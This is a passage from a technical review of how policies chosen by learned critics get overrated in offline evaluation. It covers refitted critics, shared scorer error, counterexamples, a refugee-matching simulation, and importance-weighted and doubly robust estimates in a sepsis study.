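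To evaluate the policy that selects with all $K$ scores, a developer can ask the judge to score the winner once more. With four candidates and three scores each, this takes 13 calls in total. The new score must be independent of the earlier ones. In simulations where scores had a standard deviation of 0.4, a correlation of just 0.1 between repeated scores of the same candidate made Holdout's estimate 0.039 too high. Shah and Li used only simulated scores, so it is still unknown how independent a real judge's repeated scores are.

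### Refitted critics for choosing among policies

In *Offline Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) tested refitted critics on a larger scale. For each of ten simulated control tasks, they trained 256 policies with different algorithms and settings. They scored every policy with the critic from its own training and again with a new critic fitted by FQE. They then ran each policy for 100 episodes to measure its actual return.

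The training critics overestimated nearly all the policies. The overestimates were smallest for cloned policies, larger for policies that imitate logged actions with extra weight on those the critic scores highly, and largest for D4PG, an algorithm that maximizes the critic's score without keeping the policy close to the logged actions. On the simulated humanoid tasks, D4PG's policies looked best but were actually the worst. Overlap wasn't the only cause, because the critics also somewhat overestimated the cloned policies, which they had not influenced.

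Refitting reduced the overestimates on all tasks and improved the ranking of the policies. For the two kinds of policy that stay close to the log, the rank correlation between FQE scores and actual returns was above 0.9 on most tasks. For D4PG on the humanoid tasks, FQE still overestimated returns considerably and ranked the policies poorly.

FQE was trained on the same log as the training critics, so this experiment replaced the network but not the data. The 2021 study of error exploitation described earlier did replace the data, and its critics had no comparable upward bias. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the view that a new network removes only part of the overlap. The sepsis and robot studies still used refitting in 2026.

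### Control classifiers for designed molecules

Drug designers face the same problem when a program searches for molecules that a classifier predicts will be active against a disease target. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, tested this with one classifier that guided the search and two control classifiers that scored the molecules without influencing the search. All three were random forests, which score a molecule by the share of decision trees that predict it is active. The first control used the same half of the data as the guiding classifier but a different random seed, and the second used the other half.

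The guiding score rose throughout the search. Both control scores lagged behind it, levelled off at much lower values and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of the particular classifier and its training data. They advised designers to stop a search when the control scores stop rising.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, argued that the search might not be the cause of the failure. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, added close chemical variants of those molecules, and found that the classifiers already disagreed on this set, none of which came from a search. For one target, EGFR, the molecules with the highest guiding scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the classifier trained on the other half. This initial gap was large enough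 to account for the gap that Renz and colleagues had seen during the search. When Langevin and colleagues built new tasks on which the classifiers agreed better from the start, the failure did not appear.

The reply weakens the argument against search algorithms, but not the argument for a held-out scorer. Picking the molecules with the highest guiding scores from an untouched set is also selection, so the winner's curse still applies. Whether a designer finds high-scoring molecules by searching or by sorting a list, their guiding scores are well above those from a classifier trained on other data.

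Neither score measures whether a molecule works, since these comparisons involved no laboratory tests. The classifiers were also weak. The three datasets had between 667 and 842 molecules each. The EGFR dataset had only 40 active molecules, so each classifier trained on half of it had about 20 to learn from. Langevin and colleagues point out that holding out data from such a small set also makes the guiding classifier worse.

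### How reuse spoils a scorer

The stopping rule that Renz and colleagues propose may well produce better molecules, but it makes the control classifier part of construction, because the control score decides when the search ends. The scorer that picked one of twenty checkpoints in the earlier example was part of construction in the same way.

That single choice among finished policies inflated the score by a limited amount, but repeated small adjustments can inflate it much more. Suppose a developer tries 100 changes that have no real effect on a policy. Each change shifts the scorer's error by an independent normal amount with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the developer keeps the changes that raise the score. The average gain per change tried is $0.005\times0.40=0.002$, too small to look suspicious, but after 100 changes the score is about 0.20 too high. If the developer had kept all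 100 changes without looking at the score, the average inflation would have been zero.

One remedy is to make all such choices using only the construction data. For their critics, Zhao and colleagues choose the normalization, the stopping point and the weights in the training objective with a second split inside the training folds, so the excluded fold plays no part in tuning the critic that labels it. They also keep one benchmark's final test episodes out of training and out of the choice of settings.

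Another option is to keep two scorers with different jobs. The first is the construction critic, which the developer can consult as often as necessary while building the policy. The second needs its own data, and the developer uses it only after finalizing the policy and the scoring method. If the developer changes the policy after a disappointing result, the new version needs a new final scorer.

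The final scorer adds little computation because it scores only one policy. Paine and colleagues fitted 256 FQE critics for each task to compare their policies. A developer who used those critics to choose a winner would need only one more, trained on patients or episodes that were not used in the choice.

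## When a held-out scorer repeats the same mistake

A final scorer trained on held-out patients may still overrate the same treatments as the critic used to build the policy, because some errors come from the type of model or from gaps in the records. Splitting the log makes the scorer's random error independent of the policy, but it doesn't remove the systematic error that two critics of the same kind share.

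Collecting more data doesn't solve this. In the example of 25 equally good doses, suppose the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 0.03 for the systematic part, which both scorers share, and 0.04 for the random part. A held-out scorer then overrates the chosen dose by 0.035 on average. If the log grows until the random error vanishes, that average rises to 0.059, because the shared error alone determines which dose is chosen.

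### The average residual on the chosen actions

Any bias left in a held-out score is the scorer's average error on the actions that the policy chose. For single decisions and a fixed scorer, Bastani and colleagues write it as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat J(\pi)\big]-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,R(s,a)\Big],$$

where the residual $R(s,a)$ is the gap between the scorer's value and the true expected outcome. Residuals on other actions have no effect on the score.

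A test of predictive accuracy instead averages the squared residuals, weighting each action by how often it appears in the log. Suppose 1% of patients received a treatment, and a scorer overrates it by 0.5 but is right about everything else. The scorer's mean squared error is only 0.0025, yet a policy that gives everyone this treatment gets a score 0.5 too high.

The three-state example shows the same thing. Suppose a new held-out scorer rates the greedy policy's actions 7, 5 and 6, and the logged actions 5, 6 and 4.

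| | True value | Construction critic | New held-out scorer | New scorer's residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, greedy action C | 2 | 7 | 7 | +5 |
| State 2, greedy action B | 5 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| State 3, greedy action C | 1 | 6 | 6 | +5 |
| Greedy policy, average | 2.67 | 6.67 | 6.00 | +3.33 |
| Logged policy, average | 5.00 | 4.67 | 5.00 | 0 |

New data corrects the error on action B but not the errors on action C. The greedy policy again scores higher, 6.00 to 5.00. The scorer's estimates are exact for every logged action, so no accuracy test on the log could reveal the problem.

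### A straight line fitted to a tent

Bastani and colleagues construct two examples to show that the defences in their survey can fail. In both, the model is accurate and stable and the developer splits the data, but the estimated gain is still false.

In the first example, the action is a dose $t$ between 0 and 1. The outcome rises in a straight line to a peak of $y_{\max}$ at dose $t_0$, then falls in a straight line to zero at $t=1$, so its graph looks like a tent:

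$$f(t)=\begin{cases} t\,y_{\max}/t_0 & \text{if } t\le t_0\\ (1-t)\,y_{\max}/(1-t_0) & \text{if } t>t_0\end{cases}$$

The log contains unlimited cases, with no noise and with doses drawn evenly at random. The model is a straight line through the origin, $\hat\beta t$. Least squares sets its slope to

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\mathbb{E}[t f(t)]}{\mathbb{E}[t^2]}=\frac{(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}/6}{1/3}=\frac{(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}}{2}.$$

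This line rises all the way, so the policy chooses $t=1$. Its estimated value is $(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}/2$, and its true value is zero.

The line can still fit the log very well. With $\epsilon=1-t_0$, its mean squared error is $\epsilon(4-\epsilon)\,y_{\max}^2/12$. If the peak is 1 and lies at a dose of 0.99, the error is 0.0033, and the line explains 96% of the variation in outcomes. The policy's score is 0.995, almost as high as the true outcome at the best dose. Splitting the data doesn't change these results, because two unlimited samples produce the same line.

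Bastani and colleagues say that such an accurate model is also well calibrated, which is only roughly true. A common calibration check sorts cases into ten groups by predicted outcome and compares each group's average prediction with its average outcome. In the top group, the line's average prediction is 0.945 and the average outcome is 0.909, a gap that many developers would accept. With a hundred groups, the averages in the top group would be 0.990 and 0.50, and the error would be obvious.

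A real drug is unlikely to go from its best effect to none over such a small change in dose. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the same failure can occur in real problems without a sudden drop. When a model covers many personal characteristics and many possible actions, a simple formula will overrate some combinations and underrate others. Even if these errors average to zero, the optimizer can pick the overrated combinations.

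### A correct model with a rare action

A straight line can't represent a tent, so one might hope that a more flexible model would solve the problem. In the second example, the model family contains the true formula. There are two locations, A and B, and each refugee has one characteristic $x$, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The outcome is $bx$ plus noise in both locations, so no assignment rule can improve the average. With $t=0$ for location A and $t=1$ for location B, the model predicts

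$$\hat f(x,t)=\beta_1 t+\beta_2 x+\beta_3 tx,$$

and the true coefficients are $0$, $b$ and $0$.

Now suppose that earlier officials sent almost everyone to B, at random. For these people $x$ and $tx$ are identical, so their outcomes determine only the sum $\beta_2+\beta_3$, which is about $b$. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, so it divides $b$ equally between the two, which makes that penalty smallest. The fitted model therefore correctly predicts $bx$ at B but wrongly predicts $bx/2$ at A.

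The resulting policy sends people with positive $x$ to B and people with negative $x$ to A, where their predicted outcome is only half as bad as the true one. The residual for someone sent to A is $-bx/2$, a positive number, and the average over everyone is

$$-\frac b2\,\mathbb{E}\big[x\,\mathbf 1(x<0)\big]=\frac{b}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.20\,b.$$

The true gain is zero, but a scorer fitted to a separate sample divides $b$ in the same way and produces almost the same false gain. Bastani and colleagues prove that as the sample grows, the model's squared error can shrink to zero and separately trained models can converge on the same coefficients, while the bias stays above about $0.13\,b$. The bias persists even with random assignment, a correct model family, an accurate and stable model, and sample splitting. Because $b$ can be any size, the false gain can be too.

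The proof requires location A to become rarer as the sample grows, and the penalty to shrink more slowly than A's share of the cases. If A's share stayed fixed while the penalty shrank to zero, the false gain would eventually disappear, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge for correct model families in general.

The strength of the penalty therefore matters. With unlimited data, a share $p$ of people at B and a penalty of $\lambda$, the coefficient on the interaction is

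$$\beta_3=\frac{b\,\lambda p}{p(1-p)+\lambda(1+p)+\lambda^2},$$

and the false gain is $\beta_3/\sqrt{2\pi}$. If 1% of people went to A, a penalty of 0.1 produces a false gain of $0.18\,b$ and a penalty of 0.001 produces one of $0.03\,b$. But a developer who tunes the penalty for predictive accuracy would hardly notice the difference. When $b$ and the noise variance are both 1, the mean squared prediction error is 1.005 with the larger penalty and 1.000 with the smaller one.

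### Refugee matching with nothing to gain

Bastani and colleagues also ran a simulation based on refugee resettlement in the United States, where agencies assign refugees to locations and record whether they have work after 90 days. Bansak and colleagues (2018) and Ahani and colleagues (2021) had proposed predicting each refugee's chance of employment in every location, then choosing the assignment with the highest predicted total employment. They reported employment gains of 22% to 75%, which they estimated with the same model that chose the assignment.

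The simulation has 43 locations. It draws refugees' age, education, country of origin and other characteristics from the proportions in the 2018 study, and assigns past refugees to locations at random, in the proportions that the study observed. The probability that a refugee with characteristics $x$ finds work in location $t$ is

$$f(x,t)=\tfrac12 f_X(x)+\tfrac12 f_L(t).$$

Some refugees are more likely to find work than others, and some locations offer better chances, but a good location helps every refugee equally. When every location is full, swapping two people changes who is likely to be employed but not the expected number employed. So no assignment can beat random assignment, and any estimated gain is false.

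In each of 250 runs, a model trained on data from 33,000 past refugees assigned 1,000 new refugees to locations without exceeding the locations' capacities. Bastani and colleagues tried three types of model. LASSO regression uses a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, and their version included interactions between personal characteristics and locations. Honest random forests average many decision trees, using one set of cases to choose each tree's splits and another to calculate its predictions. Gradient-boosted trees add up many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before. Both tree methods used a separate model for each location.

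They scored each assignment with the model that produced it and with importance weighting. For one assignment per model type, they also refitted the model to 250 bootstrap samples of its training data and scored the assignment with each refitted model.

| Model | Same model scores the assignment | Refitted models score it | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO regression | Moderate false gain | False gain at least as large | No bias, very noisy |
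| Honest random forests | Moderate false gain | Most of the false gain disappears | No bias, very noisy |
| Gradient-boosted trees | Extreme false gain | Smaller but still large false gain | No bias, very noisy |

All three types of model had passed accuracy and calibration checks. The 2018 study's method, in which boosted trees choose an assignment and then score it, still produced a false gain of around 60%, which is within the range of the published gains.

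The LASSO result is the clearest sign of systematic error. Bastani and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between the regression formula and the more complicated way characteristics affect employment. Because LASSO is stable, each refitted model makes much the same errors. In the 2021 study, Ahani and others refitted a LASSO model to bootstrap samples and presented the narrow range of positive gains as evidence of robustness. The simulation shows that the same check can produce positive estimates when no gain is possible.

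The results for the other models are harder to interpret. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original cases, so refitted models share some of the original model's random error as well as its systematic error. Because the simulation didn't include scorers trained on an entirely separate sample, it doesn't show how much of the false gain from forests and boosted trees would remain under a proper split.

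Importance weighting removed the bias but was too noisy to be useful. It counts only refugees whose randomly assigned location matches the policy's choice. If all 43 locations were equally large, about 23 of the 1,000 refugees would match. With an employment rate of 34%, as in the 2018 test data, about eight of them would have jobs, and chance alone would typically move the estimate by 35% of its value. Bastani and colleagues consider it especially dangerous to have enough data to train a convincing model but too little to refute it.

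They also warn against using the simulation to rank the models, because with other settings LASSO and the forests had larger biases than the boosted trees. The simulation also doesn't show that the real policies don't work. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) have since applied importance weighting and doubly robust estimates to that question in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*.

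### A greedy policy under a held-out critic

The true answer is known in the refugee simulation, but not in a similar case from Hossain and colleagues. They used their held-out critic to score six policies under four conditions: a shift over time, a shift between subgroups, and moderate and severe artificial changes to the data. The table shows each policy's lowest average score and highest catastrophic rate across the four conditions. The last column, from a separate test, shows how often each policy chose an action that the frozen actor gave a probability below 0.001.

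| Policy | Lowest score | Highest catastrophic rate | Actions the actor almost never takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen actor | 0.0305 | 7.43% | 0.19% |
| Critic-greedy | 0.0541 | 0% | 99.86% |
| CQL | 0.0321 | 0% | Not reported |
| IQL | 0.0321 | 0% | Not reported |
| Actor combined with trained prior | 0.0296 | 10.78% | 0.12% |
| Actor combined with critic-based prior | 0.0300 | 12.00% | 4.76% |

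Hossain and colleagues never name the dataset behind these results. The subgroups and the thresholds on action probabilities suggest that it contains records with a limited set of possible actions. The simulated robots have continuous actions, so these scores shouldn't be compared with the robots' scores. The greedy policy's score of 0.0541 also can't be compared with its 0.0330 under the original deployment critic, because the two critics may have different scales.

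The greedy policy scored 0.0541 in all four conditions, 77% higher than the frozen actor. The other five policies scored between 0.0296 and 0.0325. The share of the greedy policy's actions counted as unlikely stayed at 99.86% when the threshold was raised from 0.001 to 0.05, so the actor gave almost none of those actions a probability between these two values.

The greedy policy may lead because it is much better than the others, or because both critics overrate the same unfamiliar actions. Hossain and colleagues report no rollouts for this dataset, so they can't rule out either explanation, and shared error is a serious possibility. They say that the scorer's data split was independent of the trained prior, but not that it was independent of the deployment critic. The catastrophic rate of zero doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, because a cloned network that always took its most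 probable action had the same rate.

In the robot tasks, rollouts can directly check the same kind of scorer. For a two-legged walking robot with the goal that emphasizes speed, the scorer gave the frozen actor 2.562 and the actor combined with a trained prior 2.904. But in rollouts, the frozen actor beat every combination of actor and prior by at least 2,030 points. Neither policy was built with a critic, so the winner's curse can't explain the reversal.

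One likely reason is that the scorer and the rollout measure different things. Hossain and colleagues appear to use one scorer for all the policies, with next actions in its targets drawn from a single Gaussian policy. If so, its values estimate the return when the robot takes one new action from a logged state and then follows that Gaussian policy. In a rollout, the robot follows the new policy throughout and may soon reach states that the log doesn't contain. Another scorer trained this way with a different seed would have the same flaw.

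### How much of an error carries over

If two scores share part of their error, how much of the winner's excess reappears in the held-out score? Shah and Li give a formula for repeated scores from a judge. In their model, score $k$ for candidate $m$ is

$$R_{m,k}=\mu_m+\sigma\big(\sqrt{\rho}\,U_m+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_{m,k}\big),$$

where $\mu_m$ is the judge's true average for the candidate. The error $U_m$ affects all of the candidate's scores, while $Z_{m,k}$ affects only one. Both are standard normal, so the errors in any two scores of the same candidate have a correlation of $\rho$. A policy selects on the average $a_m$ of $J$ scores. The expected error in a held-out score is then

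$$\frac{J\rho}{1+(J-1)\rho}\,(a_m-\mu_m).$$

The fraction is the covariance between the held-out score and the selection average, $\rho\sigma^2$, divided by the variance of that average, $\sigma^2\big(\rho+(1-\rho)/J\big)$.

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.4 and the winner's selection average is 0.50 too high. If the policy selected on one score, 0.40 of that error also appears in the held-out score on average, making it 0.20 too high. If the policy selected on the average of seven scores, the fraction rises to 0.82 and the held-out score is 0.41 too high on average. Averaging seven scores cancels most of their separate errors, so most of the remaining error is shared with the held-out scorer.

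The same calculation applies to critics whose errors follow this pattern, and it shows that using an ensemble to choose the policy can increase a held-out critic's overestimate. With the 25 equally good doses, an error of 0.05 per critic and $\rho=0.4$, replacing one construction critic with the average of seven lowers the construction score's overestimate of the chosen dose from 0.098 to 0.068. But a held-out critic's overestimate rises from 0.039 to 0.056, because the choice now depends more heavily on the error that all the critics share.

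Shah and Li simulated selection on seven scores, each with a standard deviation of 0.4. For the candidates the policy chose, the held-out scores were too high by an average of 0.183 at $\rho=0.4$ and 0.307 at $\rho=0.8$. These candidates also had lower true averages than the ones a policy with independent scores would have chosen, so correlated errors harmed the selection as well as the evaluation.

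### What makes a scorer more independent

More data from the same source mainly reduces random error, but data that fills a gap in the log can also reduce systematic error. In the ridge example, suppose half of the refugees in a new sample go to each location. With the same penalty of 0.1, a scorer fitted to this sample overstates the policy's value by $0.05\,b$, compared with $0.18\,b$ when only 1% went to A.

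A different type of model helps if it can represent what the first one missed. In the tent example, any model that can bend sharply near the peak would expose the mistake. But models that look different can share a tendency, such as pulling estimates towards zero where data are scarce. Suppose the ridge scorer had a separate slope for each location instead of a shared slope and an interaction. With 1% of refugees at A and the same penalty, its slope at A would shrink to $0.09\,b$, and the false gain would grow from $0.18\,b$ to $0.33\,b$.

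In two studies of language models, changing the model reduced the shared error but left a good deal of it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Errors had a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same model and 0.591 between answers from different models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied judges. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models.

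It is less clear which models to combine. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar errors among models with the same developer or underlying architecture, but the two 2026 studies found no clear effect of model family. The 2025 study also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, so choosing the two most accurate models could make a scorer less independent. These results come from language tasks, and the correlation between two sepsis critics could be quite different.

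New inputs can remove errors that more cases or another model would not. Two critics that use the same twenty measurements will both have the bias against vasopressors, even if one is a neural network and the other a random forest. A scorer that also uses nurses' notes might correct this bias if the notes record how ill the patients looked at the bedside.

### What can reveal a shared error

A policy that moves far from the logged actions is a warning sign, because both critics must then extrapolate. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) checks for this in its study of 14,971 sepsis patients. It uses the 100 most similar cases to estimate how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment, and rules out any treatment with an estimated probability of zero. It also considers only policies with an effective sample size of at least 200 on the validation patients, who make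 up a fifth of the total. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision.

Such a check would flag the greedy policy of Hossain and colleagues and the ridge policy, which sends half of the refugees to a location that almost nobody went to before. But it would miss the tent example, where the log contains every dose equally often. It would also miss the vasopressor problem, because the estimate for a common treatment can still be biased. The threshold matters too, because with 100 similar cases a single recorded use makes a treatment eligible, and one outcome is very little evidence of its value. Distance from the log shows only that the scorer has little evidence, so an unfamiliar treatment may still be good.

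Another test compares several scorers. If they disagree more about the new policy's actions than about logged actions, at least one of them is unreliable on the new policy's actions. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the scorers are right, because they may all share the same error. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

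When two scorers disagree, the true value may lie outside the range between their estimates. The two ridge models estimate gains of $0.18\,b$ and $0.33\,b$ for a policy whose true gain is zero. Averaging them, or taking the lower value as a cautious estimate, would still overestimate the gain.

Measuring the shared error requires information from outside the group of scorers. Afrin and Shihab show how two external measurements can correct the estimated covariance between graders' errors, but only if the errors in those measurements meet explicit independence conditions. For repeated scores from one judge, Shah and Li suggest randomizing the order of calls and using separate sessions. This can expose errors that come from shared calls or change over time, but it would not detect a judge that overrates long answers in every session.

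## Evaluation that does not rest on a critic

Observed outcomes can expose an error that every critic in a group shares. A researcher can collect these outcomes by running the new policy, or take them from the log and reweight them to match what that policy would have done.

### Running the policy

Hossain and colleagues ran five episodes for each of five random seeds for every combination of method, robot task and goal. The table breaks down by goal the averages given earlier for the frozen actor and for three methods that move its actions up a critic's slope with the same steering strength, $\beta=1$.

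| Policy | Speed goal | Balanced goal | Efficiency goal | All 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen actor | 2,501 | 1,614 | 406 | 1,507 |
| Steered by IQL | 2,483 | 1,428 | 405 | 1,438 |
| Steered by CQL | 2,057 | 1,602 | 410 | 1,356 |
| Steered by an ordinary critic | 103 | 872 | 338 | 438 |

A step one third as long ($\beta=3$) raised the ordinary critic's average to about 1,018. Most of that came from a running robot whose episodes never end early. On the two tasks with a hopping robot, the average was only 73.

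The step moves the hopping robot's actions away from those in the log, and the robot soon falls. An average of critic values over logged states can easily fail to reflect the fall. It scores one action in each logged state, and the robot was still upright in most of those states. A perfect critic would include the coming fall in the action's value, but a critic fitted to the log has few examples of such actions to learn from.

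Small changes to a policy can have large effects once it controls every step. In a harder test, a two-legged robot's frozen actor had an average return of 4,920. Combining it with a trained prior, weighted 0.9 on the actor and 0.1 on the prior, cut the return to 78, although no critic had influenced the policy.

The held-out scorer missed many failures of this kind. It rated the prior alone above the frozen actor in 8 of the 12 combinations, but the prior had the higher return in only 2, so at least 6 of the scorer's comparisons were wrong.

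Rollouts are noisy too. For the two-legged robot with the speed goal, the ordinary critic's method at $\beta=3$ averaged 1,260 over 25 episodes, with a 95% interval from 758 to 1,823. But more episodes would narrow that interval around the true value.

### What a rollout costs

The 3,900 episodes in the main experiment took about 35 minutes on one graphics card. In a hospital, each episode is a patient's stay, and a bad policy harms patients while researchers are measuring it. A randomized trial would need about 2,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 15% to 12%. A simulator fitted to patient records avoids that harm but brings back model error.

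### Reweighting recorded outcomes

Suppose first that each patient needs only one decision. Let $b(a\mid s)$ be the probability that clinicians give treatment $a$, and $\bar r(s,a)$ its expected reward. Importance weighting multiplies each recorded reward by $w=\pi(a\mid s)/b(a\mid s)$. For patients in state $s$, the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}_b[w\,r]=\sum_a b(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}\,\bar r(s,a)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\bar r(s,a),$$

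which is the new policy's value in that state. The clinicians' probabilities cancel, provided that they sometimes give every treatment the new policy might choose.

In the following example, 100 similar patients received one of two treatments at random. Survival counts as 1 and death as 0.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the old policy | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability under the new policy | 0.4 | 0.6 |
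| Weight | 0.5 | 3 |
| Patients treated | 80 | 20 |
| Survivors | 60 | 10 |
| Survival predicted by a critic | 75% | 90% |

The critic's estimate is correct for A but much too high for B. It predicts that 78% of patients survive under the old policy and 84% under the new one. Importance weighting puts the new policy's survival rate at $(0.5\times60+3\times10)/100=0.60$, so the new policy is worse than the old one, under which 70% of patients actually survived.

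If a policy chooses at random, the doubly robust formula averages the critic's predictions over the policy's actions:

$$\hat J_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_i)\,\hat Q(s_i,a)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

The critic predicted that 18 of the 20 patients who received B would survive, but only 10 did. The correction is therefore $3\times(10-18)/100=-0.24$, which lowers the estimate from 0.84 to 0.60.

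This works for any critic that is fixed before the test outcomes are observed. The expected value of $w\hat Q(s,a)$ equals the first term in the brackets, by the same cancellation as before, so the critic drops out on average and only the expected reward remains. Even the construction critic could serve as $\hat Q$ without biasing the result, provided the treatment probabilities are known and the test set is separate.

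Optimization and testing don't have to be completely separate. In their 2025 paper on inference-aware policy optimization, Bastani and colleagues let the optimizer see the test cases' characteristics and withhold only their treatments and outcomes. They say this is enough to avoid the winner's curse in the final estimate.

The critic still affects how noisy the estimate is. Suppose 24 patients had received B by chance and 76 had received A, with the same survival rates. Importance weighting would give 0.645. The doubly robust estimate would be 0.552 with the critic above, but exactly 0.60 with an accurate one.

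Both methods are less reliable when the treatment probabilities must be estimated. A doubly robust estimate still approaches the true value as data accumulate if either the estimated probabilities or the critic is accurate. But the unrecorded signs of illness in the earlier vasopressor example could make both inaccurate.

### Long stays, many doses and clipped weights

For a sequence of decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step. In the example, the average squared weight is $0.5^2\times0.8+3^2\times0.2=2$. If a patient goes through $T$ similar decisions, this average becomes $2^T$. The effective sample size is roughly the number of patients divided by this average, so 500 patients give an effective sample size of about 250 after one decision and 8 after six.

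This gets worse when there are many actions. If the log contains 25 doses in equal proportions and the new policy always picks the same dose, only one patient in 25 matches it at the first step, and only one in 625 matches it at both of the first two steps.

Some methods weight each reward only by the ratios up to the step where it occurs, which reduces the noise from early rewards. This doesn't help in the sepsis problem, because the only reward comes at the end of the stay.

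Researchers often clip the weights, replacing any weight above a limit with the limit. Clipping reduces noise but introduces bias. With a limit of 2 in the example, the importance-weighted estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.50. The doubly robust estimate rises to 0.68, because the correction shrinks to $2\times(10-18)/100=-0.16$. A third of the critic's original error has returned, and if the critic had helped build the policy, part of the overlap would have returned too.

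### The sepsis study

Pei and colleagues combined these methods to evaluate the sepsis policy that picks among eight doses proposed by a language model. The critic that picks the dose, an ensemble of three networks, takes no part in the evaluation. Instead, Pei and colleagues fitted three FQE networks for each policy and averaged their predictions. They also trained a separate model to estimate the clinicians' treatment probabilities.

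Their doubly robust estimate extends the formula above to a whole stay:

$$\hat J=\frac1n\sum_i\hat V(s_{i,0})+\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_i\widetilde W_{i,t}\Big[r_{i,t}+\gamma\hat V(s_{i,t+1})-\hat Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\Big]$$

Here $\hat V(s)$ is the average of $\hat Q(s,a)$ over the new policy's actions, and the term in brackets is how much better or worse a step turned out than the FQE networks predicted. The weight $\widetilde W_{i,t}$ is the product of patient $i$'s ratios up to step $t$, divided by the sum of these products over all patients. Pei and colleagues clip each ratio to between 1/20 and 20. The table shows their results for the 500 test patients.

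| Policy | Doubly robust value | FQE value | Effective sample size | Ratios clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (estimated) | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 | 0% |
| Language model with critic selection | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 | 47% |
| Critic-greedy | 0.931 | 0.684 | 1.1 | 92% |

The doubly robust estimate of the gain over the clinicians is 0.214, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. Pei and colleagues consider agreement between importance weighting and FQE more informative than either estimate alone, because importance weighting tends to fail through noise and FQE through extrapolation. But the doubly robust estimate includes the FQE predictions, so it is not independent of FQE. FQE accounts for 0.118 of the gain, and the weighted corrections account for the other 0.096.

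Those corrections depend on very few patients. The effective sample size is only 1.9, and one patient holds two thirds of the total weight. The interval also leaves out error from training the models. Removing the clipping changes the estimate only from 0.881 to 0.877, but the estimate without clipping also depends on a handful of patients.

The clipping shows how far the policy departs from clinical practice. If the estimated treatment probabilities are right, the average ratio is 1, so at most 5% of the ratios can exceed 20, and most of the clipped ratios must be below 1/20. This means that in at least 42% of the decisions, the clinicians gave a dose that the policy was less than a twentieth as likely to choose as they were.

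The size of the gain is also hard to believe. Pei and colleagues warn that their values are not changes in mortality, but the reward scale allows a rough check. Test patients went through 9.6 decisions on average, so if all of them survived and their stays kept the same length, the value would be about 0.92. An estimate of 0.881 would then mean a mortality of about 2%, compared with the 15.2% recorded. The upper end of the policy's interval, 0.968, is above the value for universal survival. Without the preference for doses on which the critic's halves agree, the policy had an estimate of 1.022, although no return can exceed 1.

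FQE appears to underestimate the value of the clinicians' policy, the one with the most data. It gives 0.567, with an interval from 0.553 to 0.581, whereas recorded mortality and average length of stay imply roughly 0.64 and the doubly robust estimate is 0.667. The apparent error is almost as large as the gain FQE estimates for the new policy.

Part of the difficulty may lie in how researchers choose FQE networks. Pei and colleagues pick theirs by the squared error of the one-step target on validation patients. van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, explain why this measure can favour the wrong critic:

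$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Q-r-\gamma\hat V')^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Q-\mathcal{B}\hat Q)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r+\gamma\hat V'\mid s,a)\big]$$

In this formula, $\hat V'$ is the critic's value for the next state, and $\mathcal{B}\hat Q$ is the expected target. The first term is zero when the critic's values are the true ones. But the second term also depends on the critic, and a critic can reduce it by predicting values that vary too little.

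Suppose a patient is equally likely to improve and then survive (+1) or to worsen and then die (−1). Ignoring discounting, the correct values are 0 at the start, then 1 after improvement or −1 after worsening. Their squared one-step error is 1 on the first step and 0 on the second, an average of 0.5. A critic that predicts 0, then 0.5 or −0.5, has a squared error of 0.25 on both steps, so choosing the critic with the lowest average would select the wrong one. The tournament that van der Laan and colleagues propose instead multiplies each candidate's one-step error by the difference between its prediction and another candidate's, then averages the result over held-out data.

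In the sepsis evidence, the test patients' outcomes are independent of the selection critic because they played no part in training, but after weighting, very few of them contribute to correcting the estimate. The FQE networks are only partly independent. They share no parameters with the selection critic, but they learned from the same patients and measurements. The critic-greedy policy's score is another reason for caution, because it equals or nearly equals the recommended policy's score by FQE and exceeds it by the doubly robust estimate, even though the critic-greedy policy departs much further from the recorded treatments. Pei and colleagues prefer their own policy because it needs less clipping, and say that a prospective evaluation must come before any clinical use.

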